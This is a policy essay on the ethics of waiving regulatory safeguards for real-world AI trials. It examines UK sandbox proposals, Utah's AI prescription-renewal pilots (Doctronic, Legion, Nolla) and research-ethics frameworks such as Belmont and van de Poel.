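# The ethics of exempting AI systems from safeguards during real-world trials

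## What is waived when an AI system is tested on the public

Several governments now let companies test AI systems on real people while the authorities suspend, loosen or decline to enforce some of the usual rules. One such pilot, in the US state of Utah, lets an AI system renew certain prescriptions. The British government wants a general power to set rules aside for trials, and has suggested using it for software that reads hospital scans and for delivery robots on pavements. Supporters argue that much regulation predates the technology, and that live use is the quickest way to find out which rules are still useful. But the people who lose the protection of these rules are seldom the ones who asked for the trial.

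A *real-world trial* is the use of an AI system on actual people or in public places, for a limited time, partly to learn how it performs. An *exemption* is an authority's decision to waive, modify or not enforce, during the trial, a rule that would normally apply to the system. A *participant* is a person who uses the system or whom the system directly assesses. A *bystander* is a person who faces the trial's risks without using the system and without having been asked, such as a pedestrian who shares the pavement with a delivery robot.

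### Trials, tests and launches

When developers test software that reads X-rays in the laboratory, they run it on archived scans for which they already know the correct diagnosis, so a wrong answer harms nobody. In a real-world trial, a hospital might use the software for six months on patients who are waiting for a result, and a wrong answer may send someone home with an untreated tumour. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, has proposed an intermediate level of testing in a simulated environment, which imitates real-world conditions but is closed off from the real world.

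An ordinary product launch also exposes patients, probably many more than a trial does. By then, however, the company has met whatever conditions the law sets for sale, and the use has no end date. Monitoring after launch means collecting complaints and error reports. Like a trial, it produces knowledge, but nobody has to decide by a set date whether the product should stay on the market.

There is a good case for trials in live settings, because archived scans cannot show how a tired radiologist reacts to an AI system's confident wrong suggestion. But a company can often run such a trial and obey every rule, so it needs an exemption only where a rule forbids what the trial would examine. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes two kinds of rules that can create this problem: rules written for work done by a person,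 and rules written for products that stay the same after they go on sale.

### The kinds of exemption

An authority that *waives* a rule suspends it for the length of the trial. For example, some financial regulators have let start-ups serve a limited number of customers without the licence the law normally requires.

A *modified* rule stays in force, but its content changes. British regulations on medical radiation require a trained professional to justify every X-ray or CT scan, and a registered professional to take responsibility for its interpretation. Software may flag an abnormality or draft a report, but it may not work alone. DSIT has suggested a pilot that would change these regulations so that AI could read scans autonomously.

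Under *enforcement forbearance*, the rule stays in law but the authority promises not to act on breaches. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Upstart, an online lender that assessed applicants with machine learning, that its staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act did not change, and an applicant who suspected discrimination could still sue.

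*Suspended fines* are a narrower concession. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that tests a system in an official programme pays no administrative fine for a breach if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can still halt the testing. The concession may protect companies less than it seems to, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market, after testing. It matters more for other laws, whose fines are also waived if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test.

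Some programmes offer advice without waiving any legal requirements. France's data protection authority deliberately calls its programme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox", because European data protection law allows no derogation. Britain opened an advisory programme for legal services in June 2026, and the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* states that legal requirements will remain the same. Clients may still encounter the software, because companies can test their products in real-world conditions under supervision, according to the Legal Services Board, one of the regulators involved. A trial without any exemption can therefore still put people at risk, though they keep every protection they had before.

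### A check beforehand and a remedy afterwards

The ethics of an exemption depend more on when the lifted rule would have taken effect than on whether lawyers call the exemption a waiver or a modification. A licensing rule requires someone competent to examine the system or the company before the public encounters it, which protects even people who would never have noticed that anything went wrong. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, applies after the harm occurs. It compensates the injured person, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care.

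Lifting a licensing rule makes a bad system more likely to reach the public, but people it injures can still claim compensation. Lifting liability moves the cost of an injury from the company to the injured person. A government can defend lifting a licensing rule by arguing that the check was redundant or that close supervision replaces it during the trial, but neither argument justifies lifting liability. Immunity from claims is worth little to the company if the system is as safe as its maker believes, but a great deal if the system is dangerous, in which case the injured people pay for it. Insurance or a compensation fund can address the reasonable concern that a small firm may stay out of a useful trial because it cannot predict how a court would treat a new kind of error, and both leave the injured person with somebody to claim from.

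The right to sue does not make an advance check dispensable. Compensation cannot undo a death. A patient may never learn that the software missed their cancer, and so never bring a claim, and a start-up that has run out of money cannot pay. The advance check matters most where harm is irreversible or hard to trace, and both kinds of harm are common in medicine.

Fines go to the state, so suspending them takes nothing from the victim, though it removes one of the company's reasons to follow the rules that still apply. The EU's AI Act exempts a company from fines if it keeps to the testing plan, but the company remains liable for damage that the testing causes to others.

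An exemption can also weaken a remedy without changing liability law. At present, a registered professional is accountable for the reading of a British patient's scan. If software reads the scan alone, the patient has to show that the hospital or the manufacturer was at fault, which will probably be harder to prove. DSIT has promised that consumers' rights to redress would remain unaffected. Those legal rights would stay the same, but the modified rule would remove the person against whom a claim is easiest to make.

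### How sandboxes came from finance to AI

Most exemptions for AI trials come, or would come, through a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which an authority supervises the testing of a new product, sometimes with exemptions and sometimes only with advice. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, uses the term more narrowly, for programmes that modify or disapply legal requirements, and calls the others advisory sandboxes.

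*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, by the legal scholar Ahern (2025), traces the idea of the regulatory sandbox to Sir Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who in 2015 modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. Selected companies tested products on a small scale while the regulator guided them through rules not written for such products. The practice is older than the name, since in 2004 the central bank of the Philippines relaxed its rules so that two telecommunications companies could pilot mobile money. It watched the results closely and issued general guidelines five years later.

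Regulatory sandboxes spread fast. By 2024, Ahern counted financial sandboxes in nineteen of the EU's twenty-seven member states. The AI Act then required every member state to set up at least one for AI. In the United States, the SANDBOX Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules. Regulators have disagreed from the start about whether a sandbox should relax rules at all, and the more traditional ones have refused to relax them.

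The evidence does little to settle that disagreement. According to figures cited by DSIT, the Financial Conduct Authority's innovation programme shortened the route to market by 40 per cent. DSIT also expects companies in its own lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without it. Ahern finds little empirical research on what sandboxes achieve. There is a positive correlation with venture investment, and policymakers report mixed results on competition. These results all concern speed, money or market entry. None shows whether customers came to more harm inside a sandbox than outside it, which is what one would most want to know before extending the model from payment apps to hospitals.

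The word "participants" also changed meaning between medicine and finance, since it refers to patients in a clinical trial but usually to companies in a sandbox. When DSIT asks what safeguards participants will need, it gives the example of protecting their patents. A sandbox can therefore copy the small scale and fixed period of a clinical trial without giving an established role to the people on whom the product is tested.

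### The AI Growth Lab and its red lines

Britain's AI Growth Lab, which DSIT proposed in October 2025, would be a single sandbox for the whole economy that could lift rules. Parliament would pass an Act allowing ministers to create individual sandboxes through secondary legislation, each for one innovation, such as AI for planning assessments. That legislation would allow temporary changes to specified regulations. Every company admitted would hold a licence setting out its own safeguards, monitoring and restrictions, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time. If a pilot went well, ministers might make the change permanent, again by secondary legislation.

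In late 2026, the power to lift rules is still only planned. In June, a minister told the House of Commons in a written answer that the King's Speech had confirmed the intention to introduce a Regulating for Growth Bill (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, the government promised that the Bill's sandbox powers would be "ready to deploy next year" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). The part already running is the advisory lab for legal services, which opened to applications from companies in August (UK government, 2026).

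The licence conditions in this design are *substitute safeguards*, which an authority imposes in place of the rule it has lifted. A substitute may protect people less well than the original rule did. Suppose a hospital lets software report scans alone, and a radiologist audits a random tenth of the reports at the end of each month. The audit will reveal whether the software makes errors more often than the staff did. But it does nothing for patients whose scans fall outside the sample, and it comes late for the others, whereas the old rule made a professional accountable for each interpretation. To judge a substitute, we therefore need to know whom the lifted rule protected and when, and whether the new condition protects the same people in time. The safeguards in the UK government's guide of July 2026 are too general to be judged this way. They include time limits and an ability to pause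 or stop testing "if risks emerge", with no indication of how much risk would justify doing so.

Under DSIT's plan, the Act would name "red lines", protections that no exemption could waive. The department intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Read literally, the list rules out the department's own example, because the radiation regulations exist to protect patients from unnecessary exposure and are therefore safety provisions. In the House of Lords in March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines that nobody could ever modify (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She gave a weaker commitment, replying that there would "indeed be safeguards" and that the design had to balance rapid reform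 against public trust.

The government could avoid the contradiction by separating a protection from the method of delivering it. Patients would have to stay as safe as before, but the pilot could change who signs the report. This distinction is sensible, but it cannot guide the decision to begin the pilot, because the pilot would be testing whether patients are as safe when software reads alone.

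A more usable test is whether any result of the trial could show the rule to be unnecessary. A trial could show that a human need not interpret every scan, for example, if the software proved more accurate alone than with a radiologist checking it. But no result could show that there was no need for a ban on racial discrimination, compensation for injured people, duties to keep records and report injuries, or the authority's power to halt the trial. The case for tolerating an uncertain system rests on the promise that somebody will notice harm, stop it and remedy it, so an exemption that removes the means of doing so undermines its own justification. On this test, DSIT is right to rule out waiving redress and fundamental rights, but "safety provisions" is too broad a category because it includes both rules that a trial could properly examine and rules that make the trial defensible.

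### What medical research already requires

Medicine has spent decades working out how to try unproven things on people, and much of the argument about AI trials borrows its vocabulary.

*Informed consent* is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. The judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg made voluntary consent the first requirement of the code they set down in 1947. A signature is only evidence of consent, which also requires that the person understood the information, decided without pressure and remains free to withdraw. Consent works well for participants who see a doctor or use an app, but poorly for bystanders, since a company can hardly obtain agreement from everyone who will walk past its robot.

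An *ethics review board* is a committee that examines a study before it begins and can refuse it or demand changes. Americans call it an institutional review board, and the British call it a research ethics committee. Its members ask whether the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, whether the researchers have chosen their subjects fairly, and whether the consent process is honest. US federal rules require at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. A regulator that admits a company to a sandbox does some of the same work but has a different mandate. The Regulating for Growth Bill would also strengthen British regulators' duty to consider economic growth, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, though the government says this would not undermine core objectives such as safety.

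Once the study is under way, a *data monitoring committee* independent of the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) reviews the accumulating results and advises whether to continue. In many drug trials neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the new treatment, so only this committee can see whether one group is faring worse than the other. Its independence matters because the sponsor has money and reputation invested in a good result. British proposals for sandboxes do not always preserve this separation. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) called for a statutory UK Innovation Office that would both oversee trials under modified rules and deliver the regulatory reforms when trials succeed, which would give the supervisor a stake in success.

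An authority that exempts an AI system from safeguards faces the same questions that are settled in a medical trial's protocol before the first patient enrols. Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it? What result would end the trial, and who can end it? How are the people affected protected during the trial, and what do they receive if it harms them?

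## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some of their prescriptions by answering a chatbot's questions. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, which offers free medical information through an AI system and sells video visits with doctors for $39. When a long-term prescription runs out, a clinician normally has to authorise the next supply. Doctronic proposed that its software make this decision instead.

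Utah law reserves the decision for licensed professionals, so the company needed an exemption. It applied to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to study AI and to relax rules for selected companies. Under the Utah Code, such an exemption is a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a contract that lets a company use AI despite a law that might impede it. The agency that enforces the rule, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign.

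The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and, despite its title, is the signed version. The parties signed the twelve-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The public learned of it more than two months later from the Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

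Doctronic's case for the pilot was mainly about access. The company wrote in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking the drug. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle said that patients not taking their medication leads to 125,000 preventable deaths a year nationwide, and that about 30 per cent of the problem is due to friction in getting a prescription. His examples of friction include patients who cannot afford the medicine, whom a quicker renewal does little to help.

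The evidence that Doctronic submitted came from urgent-care consultations rather than prescription renewals. An urgent-care visit starts with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a drug that someone may have taken for years still suits them. The study, which both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote, covered 500 consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

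### The rules that go unenforced

Most of the exemption is a promise not to enforce certain laws. As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement, the Division will not take action over unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal. The Division has made a similar promise about part of the state's telehealth law, which governs remote care.

The forbearance also covers doctors. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician who works for Doctronic. The Division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against that physician for being the named prescriber if they rely on the software and have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which assures the public that a licensed clinician remains responsible for each patient's care and that the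 licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". The standards do remain in law, and a patient can still sue the physician, but the Division, which would normally discipline a careless prescriber, has agreed in advance not to do so in these cases.

The agreement changes what some telehealth duties require. For example, the law requires a provider to document the patient's history and symptoms, but Doctronic's system counts as compliant if it follows the workflow in the company's proposal. The agreement also entirely waives the duty to create a medical record and make it available to each patient. No trial could show that this duty is unnecessary. Doctronic has promised to log every decision for later review, but this helps an auditor more than it helps the next doctor who treats the patient.

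All other laws stay in force, including those on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Patients and third parties harmed by the system can seek the usual remedies from Doctronic, which must also cover any claims against the Office and the Division that arise from its work. Utah has therefore lifted a check made in advance but kept the remedies for harm, which is more defensible than the reverse. Those remedies may still be hard to use, because the right to sue does not alone settle whether the company or the named physician is responsible for a mistake. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy and law professor at Stanford, argued in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors.

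Utah cannot waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the software in a newer Utah pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone uses it. The same questions apply to Doctronic. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That would be a second forbearance, in addition to Utah's. If it rests on a signal alone, it would also be looser than Utah's, because a signal sets no conditions for the company.

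### How a renewal works

A patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software checks that the name on the label matches the patient's and reads the drug and dose. If it cannot do this, it shows a message that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support.

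Next, the system checks Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records, to see whether the label is out of date. If a doctor has since changed the dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

The system then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health, and any laboratory tests the treatment requires. After comparing the answers with clinical guidelines, it either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient pays $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

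The patient may ask for a physician at any time, and the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system, may refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, though the agreement leaves the number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug.

The original list contained 192 drugs and excluded controlled substances. The list includes vitamin E, which would probably do no harm if renewed by mistake. It also includes many antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding in patients who should not take them. The state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

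Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, said at a meeting in May that the system's interpretation will suffer if a patient leaves out part of their history, deliberately or not. A doctor who has never met the patient faces the same difficulty, and Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction. If that is right, the system's interview may be more thorough than what many patients get now. But the patient's usual doctor can look at the chart. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to health records a condition of the pilot.

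### From full review to sampling

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In phase one, a licensed physician checks every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the system sends approved renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

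The move from phase one to phase two matters most to patients, because physicians then check renewals after the prescriptions go out rather than before. A physician who finds a mistake at that point can only try to reach the patient before the drug does harm. The agreement sets no deadline for this later review, though Utah officials have since written that it must happen "soon after" the prescription goes out.

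Later accounts describe phase two differently. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in that phase, and Dinsmore also describes sampling of about 10 per cent directly after the advance review. If these accounts are right, nobody would check about nine in ten renewals in the phase when the software first acts alone. The Office's public list of changes to the contract does not include a switch to sampling, so the accounts may have merged phases two and three.

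The Office has changed the condition for leaving phase one. Originally, 250 cases of any kind were enough, so a run of blood pressure renewals could have qualified the system to renew blood thinners unsupervised. Now each group of medications leaves phase one separately, after the system has handled 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one.

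Doctronic's agreement, as signed, leaves officials to judge whether the system has performed well enough to advance. It lists measures for phase one, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. The Office's public guidance describes a stricter arrangement, in which a tool ordinarily must reach "a numeric agreement rate" before it gets lighter review. Discretion has some merit, since one disagreement over a blood thinner may matter more than ten over an antacid. But it also lets officials look at the results first and then choose a standard that the results meet.

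The measures added for later phases have little to do with health. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. Phase three adds customer satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, but a patient may be satisfied with the quick renewal of a drug they should have stopped taking. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of. It also plans to review clinical outcomes annually, but the agreement lasts twelve months, so that review would come at about the time the exemption expires.

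Either side may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but nothing requires the state to end it. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office may request fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement lapses only if the company cannot produce a plan that the Office finds adequate.

### What patients learn before they agree

Before a renewal begins, Doctronic must tell the patient its name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the Office. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures before continuing. In its proposal, Doctronic adds that patients will receive notice of the programme and will consent to take part, but it does not specify what the notice will contain.

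A volunteer in an American medical study would learn much more. Federal rules require investigators to explain not only the study's purpose, risks and alternatives, but also that the activity is research and which procedures are experimental. If the study poses more than minimal risk, they must also explain whether injured volunteers will receive treatment or compensation. Investigators must tell volunteers that they can refuse or withdraw without penalty.

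A patient could acknowledge all four of Utah's disclosures without learning that the state normally reserves renewal decisions for a licensed professional, or that it has agreed not to enforce that rule. The most serious gap is that the agreement requires the same four disclosures in phase one, when a physician checks the decision before the drug is dispensed, and in phase three, when probably nobody will check it.

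### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9 per cent. A second physician looked at the contested cases. In 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

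At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew. The first physician would accept about 655 of them and question 65. The second would accept about 43 of those 65, leaving about 22 for which neither physician thought the system had gathered enough information. The system would send the other 280 patients to a physician, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, says the review "looks very reasonable". The figures suggest a cautious system, which the Office has welcomed, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. The 97 per cent figure could not have been lower than the 91 per cent, because the second physician saw only the renewals that a colleague had questioned, not those a colleague had approved. A second look at the approved renewals might have turned up objections too. The same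 problem affects a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. To measure how often two physicians agree, both would have to review a representative set of cases, including easy ones.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the system's questions did not cover it, the reviewing physician would not know about it. Agreement between the two therefore shows that the system reaches similar conclusions to a physician's from the same answers, but not that the answers were complete or that the patients stayed well.

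Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and describes the sample as small. Press accounts of the results give percentages without the number of cases. The Office has started an independent evaluation but does not appear to have published its findings.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives the fullest official account of harm, in an update from about three months after the launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's physicians had disagreed with the system in some cases, but the company rated none of these above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed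 most of those measurements until later phases.

That record is reassuring about phase one, in which a physician approved every prescription, but it cannot show how patients would have fared if the software had acted alone. It also depends on people reporting what happened, and a patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug may go to an emergency room where nobody knows how they got the prescription.

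Doctronic may also change the system before letting it act alone. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it could respond to the overcautious cases by "tun[ing] the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment. But the phase one results come from the more cautious version, and the agreement does not require Doctronic to return to advance review after such a change. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

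### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, before the state published these results, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board advises the Division on licensing doctors. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, although the Division had signed it six months earlier.

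The members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose if necessary and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review proposals beforehand.

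The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the Office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They denied any financial interest in the outcome. They saw no reason to suspend the pilot, since a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one. They also reminded the members that the board's role was advisory, and objected in a footnote that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

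The directors answered the charge of immediate danger well. If a physician approves each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, patients have much the same protection as before. But the board objected to a plan for software to renew prescriptions without that approval, and full review in phase one does not make the later phases safe. For the later phases, the directors pointed to their power to modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". The agreement gives no values for the benchmarks, so the board could not know what would count as missing them.

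According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board addressed the procedural objection on 21 May by ratifying the letter unanimously in open session, with officials from the Office and the Department present. It also voted to hold a joint meeting on how to regulate the pilots. Two public members of the board explained why they had not signed the original letter. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board with its own concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards.

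The pilot continued, but the dispute changed how the state supervises it. The Office and the board set up a joint working group, which now sees clinical proposals before the state approves them. The slides for the board list other changes, including outside validation of Doctronic's data, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, and revised terms of use to clarify liability. The board, which had no formal power, thus obtained several safeguards that the original agreement lacked, but only after patients had begun using the system.

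### The expiry date and the newer pilots

The agreement's twelve months ended in October 2026. It allows Doctronic to request one extension of up to a year, and the Office says any continuation requires a new decision. It is unclear whether the Office has granted an extension. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Physicians had approved every renewal up to then, so the company had made little use of its exemption from the licensing rule. An extension would probably cover the first renewals by software acting alone, but the Office would have to decide whether to grant it using evidence only from renewals that physicians had checked.

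The state's later agreements are stricter in some respects. Legion Health may renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. Its system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Legion must also meet pass marks, listed in a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. Physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and in more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. If both pilots measure agreement in the same way, both Doctronic's 91 per cent and its more generous figure of 97 per cent would fail Legion's first test.

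Under Legion's escalation rule, urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours", according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If a business day is eight hours, that could mean three working days, which is a long time for a patient whose answers suggest a risk of suicide.

In the autumn of 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot that goes beyond renewals. Its system diagnoses mild acne in adults from photographs and structured questions, then issues a first prescription for a cream or gel. It is not allowed to prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate cases that are severe or involve patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Acne creams carry less risk than many drugs on Doctronic's list, but Nolla's system does more, because no doctor has already decided that the patient needs the drug.

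| Pilot | Task | Review before issue | Review afterwards | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% each month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Over 98%, then over 99% |
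| Nolla | First prescriptions for mild acne | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, then weekly samples | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |

The stages for Nolla in the table come from ASCO AI in Oncology, and the pass mark comes from the Office, which describes the reviews somewhat differently. The Office says that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage and that the final stage involves monthly audits of at least 10 per cent of cases.

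The Office has also adopted a firmer rule for pilots like Nolla's, in which software diagnoses and treats. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report triggers an immediate return to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement, which covers a much wider range of drugs, has no such automatic pause.

Two more pilots, August AI's prescription renewals and Expect Fitness's exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October. The Utah Department of Commerce announced them along with a plan to bring in third-party evaluators, who will vet future proposals on clinical and technical grounds. In its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the state requested help assessing about forty more proposals.

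## When a live deployment is an experiment on people

Utah regulates its AI pilots as a licensing matter. If a pilot is also research on people, its organisers owe patients more than a business owes its customers, starting with independent ethical review and a limit on the risk they may impose to gain knowledge.

### Where treatment ends and research begins

American research ethics takes its distinction between research and treatment from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote and the US health department published in 1979. The report defines *practice* as intervention designed only to improve an individual patient's well-being, with a reasonable expectation of success. *Research* is activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge, which applies beyond the people in the study. The distinction depends on purpose, not novelty, so a surgeon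 who improvises a technique to save one patient is practising medicine. The commission still wanted radically new procedures to undergo formal research at an early stage. An activity with any element of research requires ethical review, even if it is also treatment.

Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call the separation of research from practice a "segregation model". AI trials fit this model poorly because the software can treat a patient and collect evidence about itself in the same exchange.

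Utah's pilot serves the patients who ask for renewals, but it is also meant to produce knowledge. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals in a real population "currently cannot be characterized with confidence". The office expects the pilot's monitoring to fill that gap and the evidence to inform state and federal policy. Knowledge meant for federal policy is generalisable, so by the Belmont standard the pilot contains research and should have ethical review. Whether the law requires that review is a separate question, because the federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or that tests products the FDA regulates.

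### Technology as a social experiment

The Belmont definition applies only when somebody intends to learn. In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger took a wider view, calling engineering itself a form of social experimentation because engineers cannot fully predict what their products will do once people use them. They concluded that the people affected should give informed consent. Where nobody can identify those people individually, Martin and Schinzinger proposed publishing the information a rational person would need and asking a group with similar interests and exposure to consent on behalf of those affected.

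The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, finds it unworkable to require a group's consent. Requiring unanimity may block a technology that would benefit almost everyone, but if a majority is enough, the minority has not consented. With an unfamiliar technology, the information a rational person would need may also not exist yet.

Van de Poel started from three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki and the US federal rules. He traced their articles back to general principles of medical ethics, then adapted them to technology to produce sixteen conditions.

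| Principle | What a responsible experiment with technology requires |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; a clear division of responsibilities |
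| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel regards these conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. Utah's phased pilot does well on gradual scaling but poorly on letting people influence the experiment, because patients had no evident part in designing it.

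The framework gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. Van de Poel deliberately asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because weighing benefits against risks requires knowledge that nobody has about a novel technology. That is a low standard for software that renews prescriptions for familiar drugs, whose risks doctors already know.

### The argument for research protections

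The case for treating a real-world trial as research has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet say reliably how the system will perform in live use.
2. The trial exposes people to the consequences.
3. The organisers expose them partly in order to learn.
4. Anyone who exposes people to risk in order to learn owes them the protections of research subjects.

If all four hold, the organisers of the trial owe those protections to the people it affects.

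One objection to the premise about uncertainty is that it would make every new product an experiment. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, contrasts the iPhone with a new cancer drug. The drug would have needed a decade of trials, but Apple could simply launch the phone, even though nobody knew how near-universal smartphone use would affect society. Van de Poel replies that a technology is experimental only if people have little experience of operating it. He counts Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, as experimental, but not a bridge of a known design. He admits that the line is hard to draw. Nuclear power is familiar in some respects after fifty years, but that is very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, accepts that even a new bridge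 may be experimental to some degree.

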